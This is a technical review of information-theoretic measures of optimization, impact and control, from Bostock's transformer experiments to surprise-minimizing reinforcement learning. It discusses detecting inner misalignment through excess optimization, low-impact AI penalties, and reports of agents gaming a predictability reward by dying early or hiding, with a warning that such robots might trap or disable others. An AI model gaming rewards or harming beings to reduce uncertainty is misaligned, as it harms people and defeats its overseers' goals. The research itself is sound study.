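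The models' world was a sequence of numbers. To produce the next number, a rule added 1 to each of the previous sixteen numbers, multiplied the results together, and took the remainder after division by 17 and then by 8. In 2% of cases, a random number from 0 to 7 replaced the result. The rule also added 8 at every second position, so numbers from 0 to 7 alternated with numbers from 8 to 15.

Bostock first trained each transformer to predict the next number from the previous twenty. In a second phase, the transformer wrote the numbers from 8 to 15 itself, while the rule still supplied the others. Each number the transformer wrote was an action, and the rule's next number was the outcome, which had eight possible values. Bostock reinforced the transformer's choice whenever the outcome was 0, 2, 4 or 6. A narrower version of the task rewarded only 0 and 4, and a broader one rewarded everything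 except 3 and 7. For each task, Bostock trained five models at each of four sizes, from 18,000 to 402,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). On all three tasks, the models did much better than chance, and larger models did better than smaller ones.

### Swapping actions between histories

To score a model, Bostock gave it 200 sequences, let it respond to each, applied the rule and computed the entropy of the outcomes. For the default, Bostock took the model's response to one sequence and attached it to all 200, as if the model had given the same answer whatever it saw. Repeating this with the response to every other sequence gave an average default entropy. If F is the outcome when the model responds to its own history, and F′ is the outcome when the response comes from some other history P″, the score is

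Op = H(F′|P″) − H(F).

This measures concentration against an unusual default, in which the system still acts but can't react to its circumstances. For a driver, the default would be to replay the steering movements from yesterday's drive in today's traffic. The driver gets a high score if they would have reached the office but the replay could leave the car almost anywhere.

A model's success rate is enough to predict its score if two assumptions hold. The first is that all n outcomes are equally likely by default. The second is that the model doesn't favour some successes over others, or some failures over others. If a fraction p of the outcomes count as successes and the model succeeds with probability s, each success has probability s/(np) and each failure has probability (1−s)/(n(1−p)). Subtracting the entropy of this distribution from log₂ n makes n cancel, which leaves

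Op = s log₂(s/p) + (1−s) log₂[(1−s)/(1−p)].

A success rate of 90% implies 1.37 bits when two of the eight outcomes count as successes, 0.53 bits when four do and 0.10 bits when six do. The last score is low because random choice would already succeed three times in four.

### More optimization than the task requires

Most of the measured scores were close to the predictions. A model that favours some successes over others has a lower entropy than the formula assumes, so it should score above the prediction. No model should score below the prediction, but some did, which Bostock attributes to measurement error and to default outcomes that weren't equally likely.

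Bostock treats a score far above the prediction as a sign of one kind of inner misalignment, in which a trained system pursues something other than what its training rewarded. Suppose that a model on the broadest task produces outcome 2, a success, in 85% of cases and outcome 3, a failure, in the other 15%. Its success rate implies only 0.04 bits, but its measured score would be 2.39 bits because it has eliminated the other six outcomes, most of which the task gave it no reason to eliminate.

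The experiment tested this by scoring each model on the other models' tasks. Models that Bostock had trained to produce 0 or 4 usually also did well when 2 and 6 counted as successes, and sometimes beat models of similar size that had trained on that task. Success rates alone were therefore not enough to identify which goal a model had learned. Bostock found that comparing the measured score with the score implied by the success rate separated the models by the task they had trained on, even where one task's successes were a subset of another's. For example, a model that produces 0 or 4 in 90% of cases and spreads its failures evenly has a measured score of 1.37 bits, exactly what its success rate on its own task implies. On the task that also rewards 2 and 6, its success rate rises to 93%, but that implies only 0.65 bits, leaving an excess of 0.72 bits.

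The method checks a model against goals that somebody has already listed, so it would not find an unexpected goal by itself. Outcomes can also be more concentrated than a listed goal requires without there being a hidden goal. For example, a commuter who always takes the 8:15, when any of six trains would be equally good, concentrates outcomes more than getting to work requires. In Bostock's experiment, the extra concentration did come from a different training goal, but only because the experimenter had arranged it.

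### From narrowing to impact

Bostock's original interest was a policy's impact on the world, and narrowing the future is only one way to have an impact. Another, in Bostock's words, is "flattening the possibilities out". Concentration gives a negative score to a policy that does this, and a policy that narrows some things while flattening others can score zero. Bostock therefore replaced the difference in entropy with a KL divergence between the same two distributions:

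Imp = D(F ‖ F′|P″).

The success rate again sets a minimum. If the model succeeds with probability s, and would have succeeded with probability s′ under the default, then

Imp ≥ s log₂(s/s′) + (1−s) log₂[(1−s)/(1−s′)].

The least disruptive way to move from a default success rate s′ to a given rate s is to multiply the default probability of every success by s/s′ and of every failure by (1−s)/(1−s′). This makes successes more common without changing the relative probabilities within either group. Changing those would add to the KL divergence without affecting the success rate. For a goal that someone either achieves or doesn't, the minimum divergence is the same quantity as Garrabrant's least disturbance in the reversed direction.

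The formula looks almost identical to the earlier prediction for Op, but s′ is a measured success rate instead of an assumed one, and this affected the results. Larger models had more impact, as expected, but the minimum was surprisingly low for all of them, because they often succeeded even with swapped responses. Some actions were more likely to succeed than others. For example, a 2 followed a 13 more often than it followed a 15, so a model that had learned to prefer 13 would do fairly well without using the sequence. Swapping responses between histories preserves such preferences, so the default's success rate includes part of what the training achieved.

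Impact was also worse than Op at revealing which task a model had trained on. The models still tended to be further above the minimum on the wrong task than on the right one, but the groups were less distinct. Models from the broadest task did so badly in this comparison that Bostock could not calculate a minimum for them. The minimum applies only to tasks that either succeed or fail, so an AI that tries to maximize a quantity, such as profit, would need a different formula.

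Both scores depend on which outcomes the experimenter records. If the record contains only "success" or "failure", impact always equals its minimum, so there is never any excess. Bostock notes this in response to objections to measuring impact by the state of the world at all. Bostock also describes the measure as independent of attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an AI for changing how well it could achieve other goals.

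Bostock also tried estimating each model's scores from its own predictions of the next number instead of from the rule. The estimates were about right for models trained on the broadest task. For the others, they were too low for optimization, and the fewer outcomes a task had rewarded, the larger the underestimate. Bostock suspects that the models' own success had distorted their training data. The models were still being trained on prediction while they learned to steer, and since rewarded outcomes had become common, they may have learned to predict them after any action. The estimates of impact were even less accurate. If designers wanted an AI to limit its own influence, underestimation would be the dangerous error, because the AI would exceed the limit without detecting it.

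### Derivatives in a causal network

The score based on swapped histories grew out of an earlier measure that Bostock calls differential optimization. It applies to causal networks, which are sets of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Take a house in which P is the temperature outdoors, A is the output of the heater and F is the temperature indoors. The measure compares how much F changes with P when the heater can respond and when somebody fixes its output:

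C = (∂F/∂P with A responding) / (∂F/∂P with A fixed), and Op = −log₂ C.

Suppose each degree of cooling outdoors makes the house one degree colder when the heater's output is fixed, but only half a degree colder when a thermostat controls the heater. Then C is 1/2, and the thermostat scores 1 bit. If outdoor temperatures follow a normal distribution, this agrees with the entropy calculation, because halving the spread of a normal distribution reduces its entropy by exactly 1 bit. The result is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit, since the units cancel in the ratio.

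For normal distributions, Bostock also derives a version of impact, −ln C + C(C−1), measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). Bostock calls it speculative and has not tested it, but it illustrates how optimization and impact scores add up. The working thermostat has an impact of 0.64 bits. A badly wired thermostat that doubles the effect of the weather has an optimization score of −1 bit and an impact of 1.89 bits. If a building has one of each, in separate rooms with independent weather, their optimization scores cancel to zero, but their impacts add up to 2.52 bits. A total optimization score of zero therefore doesn't mean that the thermostats had no effect.

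The derivatives handle chaos rather well. In the amplifier, twenty doublings magnify a small change in the starting number about a million times, whether or not the operator responds to it. That factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio and cancels, so an operator who ignores the starting number scores zero. The drain and the steerer with a fixed aim have no score, because their outcomes don't depend on the starting conditions in either case and the ratio is 0/0.

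The score's main weakness as a measure of power is that it relies on derivatives, which describe only small changes around the present situation. On the coldest night of the year, the heater runs at full output and can't respond to a further drop in temperature. C is then 1 and the score is zero, even though the heater is making as much difference to the house as it ever does. To infer power from this kind of optimization, one would also need to know the range of temperatures the heater could produce.

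### Noise in an orderly world

Adding a noise source to a predictable world changes the distribution of outcomes greatly but widens it instead of narrowing it. If outcome 0 has a default probability of 93% and each of the other seven has 1%, the noise source has a concentration of −2.44 bits and a KL divergence of +2.83 bits relative to that default. It therefore has a large impact as measured by KL divergence, even though its negative concentration makes it the opposite of power.

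The two numbers are related by an identity. With P for the new distribution and Q for the default,

D(P‖Q) = [H(Q) − H(P)] + Σ (p(x) − q(x)) · log₂ [1/q(x)].

The first bracket is the concentration. The sum is the increase in average surprise for somebody who still expects the default, where the surprise at an outcome is log₂ of one over its default probability. This average rises from 0.56 bits under the default to 5.83 under the trained policy, an increase of 5.26 bits. Adding this to the concentration of −2.44 gives 2.83, allowing for rounding. If the default is uniform, every outcome is equally surprising, so the sum is zero and the two scores are equal.

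| New source of outcomes | Concentration, uniform default | KL divergence, uniform default | Concentration, orderly default | KL divergence, orderly default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise source | 0 | 0 | −2.44 | 2.83 |
| Always outcome 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Always outcome 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.56 | 6.64 |

Measured against the orderly default, concentration is 0.56 bits both for a system that makes the usual outcome certain and for one that makes a one-in-a-hundred outcome certain. The second is surely the greater feat, and only the KL divergence is higher for it. But the KL divergence is also far higher for pure noise than for the system that makes outcome 0 certain, even though nobody could use the noise to get anything.

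Concentration is useful for checking whether events have become easier to forecast, as they should when a capable agent pursues a known goal. It is a poor way to detect disruption, because a riot lowers it. KL divergence is useful for detecting any change a system makes to the distribution of outcomes. It measures the average strength of the evidence, per outcome, that the default no longer holds. At 2.83 bits, a typical outcome multiplies the odds against the default by about seven, and two outcomes multiply them by about fifty. An inspector who must notice accidents and sabotage as well as deliberate steering would want KL divergence, but would then have to find out which of them had occurred.

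KL divergence is also much more sensitive to errors about rare events. If the seven unusual outcomes had default probabilities of 0.1% each instead of 1%, the concentration of the noise source would change only from −2.44 to −2.92 bits, while its KL divergence would double to 5.72. Few people can confidently tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, and a new AI system may have no records to consult.

### Worlds with and without an AI

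Comparing whole distributions in this way goes back at least to Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015). They wanted to give an AI a useful task and penalize it for its impact on everything else. Their default is the world in which nobody ever succeeds in turning the AI on. To make that a real possibility, they imagine sending the starting signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Impact is some measure of the difference between the probable futures if the signal arrives and those if the gas blocks it.

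One suggestion is to compare the shapes of the two distributions. Without an AI, or with a low-impact one, probability should be spread over many different futures. A powerful, unconstrained AI would optimize the future, changing the distribution's shape. The change could show up in the means, variances and peaks, which would ideally stay similar under many ways of measuring the distance between worlds.

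Armstrong and Levinstein worry that an AI might produce a distribution that formally resembles the default while the actual world is highly optimized for the AI's goal. With the orderly default, for example, an AI that wants outcome 5 could swap the probabilities of outcomes 0 and 5, so that 5 has 93% and 0 has 1%. This would leave the entropy, the height of the peak and the number of unlikely outcomes unchanged. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that a sufficiently robust set of statistics would prevent this, but any such set also specifies what the AI has to imitate. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 6.02 bits, so it would reveal this particular swap.

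If the description of the world includes the AI itself, KL divergence is infinite even for an AI that does nothing, because a world in which the AI is running has zero probability if nobody turned it on, and vice versa. Armstrong and Levinstein mention other divergences that stay finite, but they don't show that any of them would work.

Coarse-graining is a proposed way to avoid the infinity. It describes each world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing prices in Shanghai. The list must exclude the AI's own electricity consumption, which would reveal the AI's presence. Worlds with the same values for all the variables count as one outcome, and the penalty could be the largest difference the AI makes to the probability of any outcome. For the noise source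 in the orderly world, that difference is 0.805, because the probability of outcome 0 falls from 93% to 12.5%.

With billions of variables, however, this version of the penalty behaves more like a measure of concentration. Suppose a thousand futures are equally likely without the AI, and the AI replaces them with a thousand entirely different ones, also equally likely. No single probability has changed by more than 0.001. The penalty is large only if one outcome is quite probable either with or without the AI, and with so many variables hardly any outcome would be probable by default. An AI that made the world very different but kept it unpredictable could therefore receive almost no penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the formula only as an example and say that softer versions might also work.

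They handle chaos better. They imagine an AI that cooks breakfast for a fickle voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because the AI served apricots instead of biscuits, the voter chooses Alice over Bob, and Alice wins. The breakfast changed who governs, but they argue that it should not count as high impact, since many small things could have swung such an election. They therefore compare probabilities from before the event. If the AI could not have predicted the effect of the apricots, Alice's chances were the same whichever breakfast it cooked, and the impact is zero. The amplifier with a hidden offset scores zero for the same reason. An AI that *could* predict the effect would be choosing the winner, so the probabilities would differ.

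### Which default

Turning the AI off and swapping its responses are quite different defaults, and Bostock lists several more, including an action that does nothing, a random action, and the actions of a model before its final training. For the four test systems, the concentration in bits depends heavily on this choice:

| System | Default: system absent | Default: responses swapped between runs | Default: random commands |
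|---|---|---|---|
| Steerer, fixed aim | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Drain | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise source | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amplifier, offset hidden | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amplifier, offset read | 3 | 3 | 3 |

KL divergence gives the same numbers throughout the table. Swapping responses correctly gives the drain a score of zero, because its outcome is just as narrow with the wrong responses. But it also gives zero to the steerer, whose operator sends the same command on every run and never needs to react. Only the operator who reads the amplifier's offset scores above zero. A dictator who always gave the same orders would also score zero, even if the army carried them out faithfully.

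Using random commands as the default gives the intended answer in every row. The drain scores zero because its commands don't affect the outcome, and the steerer scores 3 bits because its commands do. Doing nothing is a less reliable default. If the steerer produced outcome 0 when left alone, moving it to outcome 5 would give a concentration of zero and an infinite KL divergence.

Outside the test systems, random actions can be a strange baseline. A car steered at random crashes almost at once, in any of many places, so a driver who merely stays on the road would seem immensely powerful. The model before its final training is a more sensible default for measuring what that training added, but the comparison leaves out abilities the model already had.

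A high score against the random default doesn't always mean power, even in a world of eight outcomes. For example, a machine might have one button that always produces outcome 0 and seven that each produce one of the eight outcomes at random. Pressing buttons at random gives outcomes with an entropy of 2.93 bits, and an operator who always presses the button for outcome 0 reduces this to zero. That operator's score of 2.93 bits is close to the steerer's 3 bits, although the steerer's operator can choose any of the eight outcomes and this one can guarantee only outcome 0.

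## How much a controller can reduce uncertainty about outcomes

Only some narrowing of outcomes depends on observation. The amplifier's operator can achieve nothing without reading the offset, but the drain concentrates outcomes just as well when nobody observes it. Touchette and Lloyd (2000) proved in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* that each bit a controller learns about a system allows it to remove at most one bit of entropy beyond what control without observation could remove.

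### The theorem

Engineers call control without observation "open-loop", though "blind" is a plainer word. A hand brake is blind, because it acts in the same way whatever the car is doing. A thermostat uses closed-loop, or feedback, control, because its action depends on a measurement. If X is the state of a system before the controller acts, C is the action and X′ is the state afterwards, then

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X;C).

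Here B, the blind maximum, is the most entropy that any blind controller could remove with the same actions, and I(X;C) is the mutual information between the starting state and the action. If a controller measures everything but ignores its measurements, I(X;C) is zero. The reduction on the left is measured from the entropy of the initial state, not from that of a default distribution. For the test systems, these two entropies are equal if all eight initial states are equally likely.

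Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example is a single bit that the controller can leave alone or reverse, like a lamp with a push button. Suppose the lamp is equally likely to be on or off. Pressing the button without looking leaves the chances even, so a blind controller can't reduce the uncertainty. A controller that looks first learns 1 bit and can always leave the lamp off by pressing the button only if the lamp is on. This removes 1 bit of uncertainty, the most that the theorem permits.

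Acting at random doesn't help a blind controller. If the lamp is off nine times in ten, tossing a coin to decide whether to press the button raises the entropy from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. Touchette and Lloyd show that no random mixture of blind actions reduces entropy more than the best single action.

A controller can also fall short of the limit. Suppose the lamp is off nine times in ten, and a quick glance at it is wrong one time in ten. The glance provides 0.21 bits of information. But when the lamp looks on, it is really on only half the time, so pressing the button gains nothing on average, and no other way of using the glance reduces the entropy either.

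A controller can sometimes remove more uncertainty with the same measurements by changing how it acts on them. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, consider a controller that measures how far something is from its target and moves it back by the measured distance. If the measurement errors are typically as large as the distances, and both follow normal distributions, this removes no entropy. Moving it back by half the measured distance removes 0.5 bits, which is all the information the measurement contains about the distance.

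### The proof, and what "blind" has to cover

The original proof treats the system, the controller and their surroundings as one closed system whose total entropy stays constant. The 2004 proof is more direct. Consider only the occasions on which a feedback controller chose some particular action c. Its observations have already narrowed down the state on those occasions, to the distribution p(x|c). From there it does exactly what a blind controller that always chose c would do, so it can't remove more than B:

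H(X′|c) ≥ H(X|c) − B.

Averaging over all the actions gives H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − B. Learning which action the controller took can't increase an observer's uncertainty on average, so H(X′) is at least as large as H(X′|C), and therefore

H(X′) ≥ H(X|C) − B.

Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the theorem, because H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information. The step from H(X′|C) to H(X′) explains why glancing at the lamp did not help. Someone who knew that the controller had pressed the button would be much less sure that the lamp was off, so the action still carried information about the final state that the controller had failed to use.

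The proof applies B to the narrowed distributions p(x|c), which can be quite different from the system's starting distribution. B must therefore be the largest reduction a blind controller could achieve from *any* starting distribution. The 2000 paper does not state this, but the 2004 paper writes out the maximum over all starting distributions and all single actions.

A small example shows that the wider maximum is necessary. A machine starts in state 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, so its entropy is 2 bits. If the operator's command matches the state, the machine moves to state 0. Otherwise it moves at random to one of the states 1 to 7. An operator who reads the state learns 2 bits and always gives the matching command, which reduces the entropy to zero. An operator who can't read the state does best by giving a command that can't match, such as 7. The machine is then equally likely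 to end in any of seven states, so its entropy is 2.81 bits, compared with 2.92 bits if the operator guesses among the four possible states. Reading the state therefore lowers the final entropy by 2.81 bits, which is more than the 2 bits the operator learns.

The best blind operator therefore adds 0.81 bits of uncertainty. But B is taken over all starting distributions, and it is zero because a blind operator adds no uncertainty when the state is certain and the command matches it. The theorem's limit for the operator who reads the state is then exactly 2 bits. If B were −0.81, the limit would be 1.19 bits, but that operator removes 2.

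### Crediting only what feedback adds

Starting from eight equally likely states, the test systems divide as follows:

| System | Removed by the best blind control (bits) | Added by perfect observation (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerer | 3 | 0 |
| Drain | 3 | 0 |
| Noise source | 0 | 0 |
| Amplifier | 0 | 3 |

Without observation, a controller can't reduce the entropy of the amplifier's outcomes, because a command only rearranges the possible outcomes. For the drain, the maximum reduction is 3 bits with or without observation.

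This suggests fixing plain concentration by subtracting the blind maximum and crediting a system only with the remainder. The drain then correctly scores zero. By the theorem, the remainder can't exceed the mutual information. An inspector who finds that an amplifier always produces outcome 0, even though its starting number varies, can therefore conclude that somebody is obtaining at least 3 bits about the offset.

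But the steerer also scores zero, because its command overwrites the state and the operator doesn't need to know what was there before. Someone who can erase a hard disk and write any file to it completely controls its contents, even if they never read the old ones. The blind maximum includes both narrowing that happens whatever anyone does and narrowing that somebody chose but could achieve without observing the state. Subtracting it removes both, so the repaired measure detects feedback but misses power that doesn't depend on feedback.

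*Do-Divergence* uses a different baseline. It concerns Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules by watching them, and uses KL divergence to compare the demon's results with those of a demon that takes the same mixture of actions without looking. This baseline is essentially Bostock's default of swapping responses between runs. It avoids the search over starting distributions, and the divergence can't exceed the mutual information between observation and action. But the measure has the same weakness of giving zero to a steerer with a fixed aim.

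Touchette and Lloyd provide a better test of power elsewhere in the 2004 paper. They call a system perfectly controllable from a given state if, for every possible final state, some action leads there with certainty. The drain fails this test because only one final state is reachable, and the noise source fails because no final state can be reached with certainty. The steerer and the amplifier both pass, but the amplifier's operator must know the offset to find the right command. Touchette and Lloyd therefore pair controllability with observability, which is whether measurements reveal the state. A controller can bring a system with both properties to any chosen state. The steerer doesn't need observability, because each command leads to the same final state from every starting state.

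The 2000 paper describes the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite for control, rather than all there is to it. The 2004 paper notes that some controllers aim to destabilize or mix a system, in which case they should raise its entropy. For example, someone stirring paint wants to mix it until any given particle of pigment could be anywhere in the tin.

### A short key and a large lock

Wentworth conjectured that a controller could gain one bit of optimization from one bit of observation. The conjecture resembles the theorem but uses a different measure. Wentworth counted how many bits of information the outcome would provide about the controller's goal if that goal were assigned at random. This number indicates how many different outcomes the controller can choose between.

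*One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) gives a counterexample to the conjecture. The first part of an action has to match a password, and if it does, the system copies the rest of the action into a target register. Suppose the password has 20 bits and the register has a million. A controller that knows the password can write anything to the register, which gives it a million bits of choice. A controller that guesses will be right about once in a million attempts, so on average it gets about one bit through. Observing the 20-bit password therefore adds almost a million bits of optimization.

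Learning even a one-bit password can make a large difference. Guessing it works half the time and gets about 500,000 bits through on average, so learning it adds another 500,000. This gain grows without limit as the register gets longer.

None of this contradicts the theorem. Suppose the register starts with random contents and the controller blanks it, which removes a million bits of entropy. The blind maximum, B, is taken over all starting distributions, including one in which the password is certain to be the one the blind controller always types, so B is already a million bits. Reading the password adds 20 bits to the limit, so the theorem permits a reduction of 1,000,020 bits, and the controller that reads the password removes a million. But when all passwords are equally likely, a blind controller removes only about one bit. The theorem's limit of one extra bit of reduction per bit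 of information therefore applies only in comparison with a blind controller in the most favourable starting conditions, and with a lock, a blind controller removes far more entropy in those conditions than when all passwords are equally likely.

For expected utility, a blind controller that may choose its starting state can pick the combination of state and action with the largest gain in utility. No other controller can do better on average, however much it observes, so the corresponding theorem implies nothing about information. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) takes a different approach to goals, studying agents whose rewards add up over many steps. It examines how much information about the environment their policies must contain, but not what form that information takes.

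Locks are common outside thought experiments. dr s gives the examples of a bank password, the combination of a safe and the US nuclear codes. Each is a small amount of knowledge that has large effects because someone has already built the bank, the safe or the arsenal. A commenter objected that most of the optimization went into creating the switch and very little into flipping it. That is a fair way to assign credit for the past, but who holds the codes matters more than who built the missiles when judging what could happen next.

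The controller also has to know how the lock works. To estimate how much knowledge this requires, dr s models the world as a tape of bits whose rules never destroy information. Each rule is an instruction that compares two bits and, if they match, swaps two others. On a tape of about a million bits, an address takes 20 bits, so an instruction, which contains four addresses, takes 80. A lock that swaps a thousand bits therefore needs 80,000 bits of rules, far more than the thousand bits it controls. But the instructions are repetitive, and a compressed description such as "if these two match, swap those two blocks" takes only about 90 bits. Real laws of nature are similarly regular, so a few equations can be enough to build many machines. If the controller doesn't know some of the rules, those rules will occasionally scramble bits it depends on, and the number of bits it can rely on will decay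 exponentially.

### Systems that return after a disturbance

Counting bits removed in a single step also leaves out persistence. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from anywhere in a broad basin of attraction to a much smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. One of his examples is a program that calculates the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If somebody overwrites the estimate while it is running, the program still arrives at the right answer, whereas most programs would crash or produce a wrong answer after such interference.

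Daniel Filan had pointed out that a bottle cap might count as an optimizer, since it keeps water molecules inside the bottle when they could otherwise be anywhere. The cap would count as concentrating outcomes if the default were an open bottle. Flint's definition rightly excludes the cap because the molecules start inside the bottle and stay there, so the target is no smaller than the basin. A molecule placed outside also has no tendency to return. The definition excludes a satellite too, even though its motion isn't chaotic, because a push puts it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back.

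The ball in the valley is only a weak optimizing system, because it recovers from a push but not from a barrier across the slope or from being reshaped into a cube. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier, so the combined system withstands more kinds of disturbance. Flint therefore treats optimization as a matter of degree. The robot also makes the system more fragile in one way, because changing a single bit of the robot's memory might disable it. Altair's *Draft* draws a similar contrast between the probes in the craters, whose internal structure hardly matters, and the rocket, which needs a very specific structure even to leave the ground.

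Suppose something disturbs the state of each test system after the operator has acted. The steerer still produces the commanded outcome and the drain still produces 0, while the noise source has no target to return to. In the amplifier with twenty doublings, an operator who has read the offset removes all 3 bits of uncertainty in undisturbed runs. But the operator can act only once, so if the starting number moves by about one eight-millionth after the nudge, the outcome shifts by one and the operator can't correct it. The disturbance test therefore separates reliable control from control that a slight accident can ruin, but it doesn't separate the steerer from the drain.

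A reviewer of *The ground of optimization* thought its definition contained little new. The reviewer argued that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because a disturbance that leaves the system within its basin can't stop it from reaching the target. Without that clause, the definition describes an attractor, a standard mathematical idea. Flint had acknowledged the close connection. The reviewer's more serious complaint was that the definition omits learning. An agent can steer a whole class of worlds towards its goal without knowing beforehand which of them it is in. The reviewer argued that a theory of dangerous optimization that ignores this would have to put AI in the same category as pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different remedies.

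The amplifier illustrates the reviewer's point on a small scale. Its eight offsets are like eight different worlds, and the operator has to find out which one is real before acting. The steerer's operator can obtain any of the eight outcomes without learning anything. Learning may well be essential to agency, but an operator can have just as much power without it when the system is simple enough to respond to every command as intended.

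## Learning agents rewarded for keeping outcomes predictable

A measure of power can also serve as a reward. If a learning agent is rewarded for making outcomes predictable, it will learn an easy way to do so, which shows what kind of behaviour can produce a high score. In experiments of this kind, some agents learned to play video games well, while others learned to stand still.

### A reward for familiar states

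Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, gave agents no task, only a reward for being in states like those they had already visited. The name stands for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning". After each step, the method fits a probability distribution p to the states visited so far in the current episode. The reward for the next state s is

r = log p(s).

The board in this version of Tetris has forty cells, and p records how often each cell has been full. Suppose one cell has been empty on nine steps out of ten. The agent loses 0.15 bits of reward if that cell is empty on the next step and 3.32 bits if it is full. The agent also receives p as an input, so it can learn how its actions will change what counts as familiar.

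The average loss is the entropy of the states plus the KL divergence of their distribution from p. Wentworth's expected description length has the same form, but it uses a preferred model that someone chooses, whereas the model here comes from the agent's own past. Berseth and colleagues could therefore set a goal by adding states the agent had never visited to the record of its past. When they started the record with a picture of a checkerboard, the agent arranged its Tetris blocks to resemble one.

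In a world where nothing happens, an agent can earn this reward by doing nothing. Berseth and colleagues therefore chose "unstable" environments, in which disruption comes from outside the agent. In Tetris new pieces keep arriving, and in the shooting game Doom monsters throw fireballs. To check for instability, they compared the SMiRL agent's entropy with that of a random player and that of an agent rewarded for seeking novelty:

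| Game | Novelty-seeking agent | Random player | SMiRL agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 18.6 | 17.1 | 5.2 |
| Doom (DefendTheLine) | 19.6 | 19.9 | −23.4 |
| Berzerk | 197.2 | 180.0 | 177.1 |
| River Raid | 264.4 | 269.1 | 274.9 |

The entropy for Doom can be negative because the calculation uses continuous quantities, whose probability densities can exceed 1. With random play as the default, the SMiRL agent's concentration is the difference between the last two columns. This difference is large in Tetris and Doom, small in Berzerk and negative in River Raid.

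In unstable environments, the agents learned real skills. In Tetris, they played almost perfectly and stopped losing, as did agents that Berseth and colleagues trained directly to avoid losing. In Doom, they learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself against the ground and stop at the edge, while novelty-seeking agents learned to jump off.

But these results depended on preventing agents from making outcomes predictable by ending episodes early. In Doom, agents learned to die as soon as possible because each new episode began in a similar state, so Berseth and colleagues made the player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, agents could end the game early by quickly stacking the pieces in one tower, so the researchers cleared the board after each loss and continued the same episode, which kept the loss in the agent's record.

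### The quiet room

Losing on purpose is one example of a more general failure, usually called the dark-room problem. An agent rewarded for predictable observations can find a quiet room and stay there, which concentrates its own future without affecting anything outside the room.

The problem began as an objection to the free-energy principle, a theory in neuroscience that living things act to minimize surprise in the long run. Critics objected that, if this were true, animals would shut themselves in dark rooms. Karl Friston, who developed the theory, replied with two co-authors in 2012 that each kind of animal has built-in expectations about the life it leads. An animal that expects regular meals, for example, would find an empty room increasingly surprising. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*,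 point out that an agent without preferences has no such expectations. Friston's reply also changes the meaning of low surprise, which now depends on how well the world matches the animal's needs.

SMiRL avoids this problem by using environments without a quiet room. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduces an environment that has one, TwoRoom, where a wall separates an empty room from a room full of moving particles. The agent sees only a small area around itself, and it can "tag" a particle in view to stop it permanently. An agent trained with the SMiRL reward on what it could see often hid in the empty room and left the particles moving.

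Rewarding an agent for avoiding surprise doesn't reliably make it cautious either. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025) added a SMiRL reward in a task with a predator, to teach the agent to wait at the entrance. The agent didn't learn this, which the paper attributes to the reward penalizing every surprise, dangerous or not. However, the paper prints the reward with a minus sign, which would encourage the agent to seek surprise. Unless this is a misprint, the experiment provides little evidence about SMiRL.

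### Watching the goat and fencing it in

Rhinehart and colleagues' remedy, called IC2, rewards stability in the agent's beliefs about the whole world, including the parts it can't see. A learned model turns the agent's observations into a belief q_t, which is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world at step t. Averaging these beliefs over an episode gives q̄, the distribution of the states that the agent believes the world has visited. Its entropy has two parts:

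H(q̄) = average H(q_t) + average D(q_t‖q̄).

The average of H(q_t) measures how uncertain the agent is at a typical moment, and the average divergence measures how much its beliefs change during the episode.

Rhinehart and colleagues give the example of a goat that wanders out of the agent's sight. Suppose the goat spends equal time in each of eight parts of a field. An agent that never looks always has 3 bits of uncertainty about where the goat is and never changes its belief, so H(q̄) is 3 bits. An agent that follows the goat around always knows where it is, but its belief keeps changing, so H(q̄) is still 3 bits. To bring H(q̄) close to zero, the agent has to find the goat and fence it in.

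An agent therefore has a reason to watch things if it is rewarded for lowering the entropy of its momentary beliefs, and a reason to stop them from moving if it is rewarded for lowering the entropy of the states it visits. It has to find things before it can restrain them. Its model must also include the goat, because otherwise the agent has no uncertainty about the goat's location to reduce. Rhinehart and colleagues therefore trained a separate policy to explore wherever the model's predictions were poor.

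The IC2 reward penalizes only the divergence D(q_t‖q̄), leaving momentary uncertainty unpenalized to encourage exploration. In principle this brings back the quiet-room problem, because an agent that never looks and never changes its belief gets the best possible score. In practice, IC2 was one of the two rewards that gave the agent the most control over moving objects. The other penalized both the divergence and momentary uncertainty, and added a bonus for information gained.

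Rhinehart and colleagues tested each method in three simulated worlds, with 150 runs in each. In TwoRoom, the IC2 agent sought out the particles and stopped them. In a room with a bouncing box, it usually walked up to the box and froze it. The agent with the other successful reward tended to trap the box against a wall, leaving it to bounce back and forth in a small gap. Agents rewarded only for information found the moving objects and watched them without interfering. Agents rewarded for empowerment also failed to gain control.

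To score the agents in TwoRoom and with the box, Rhinehart and colleagues calculated the entropy of the moving objects' positions, excluding the agent's own, so an agent can't improve its score by hiding. The same precaution would help any measure of concentration, because an AI system that shuts itself down also makes its own future very predictable.

Fencing in a goat is a form of power, but rewarding a robot for that kind of power is worrying. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several robots rewarded for keeping outcomes predictable would probably learn to trap or disable one another. They also warn that such a robot, if deployed among living things, might trap or destroy them unless it expected cooperation to reduce its uncertainty more.

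### Choosing between more and less entropy

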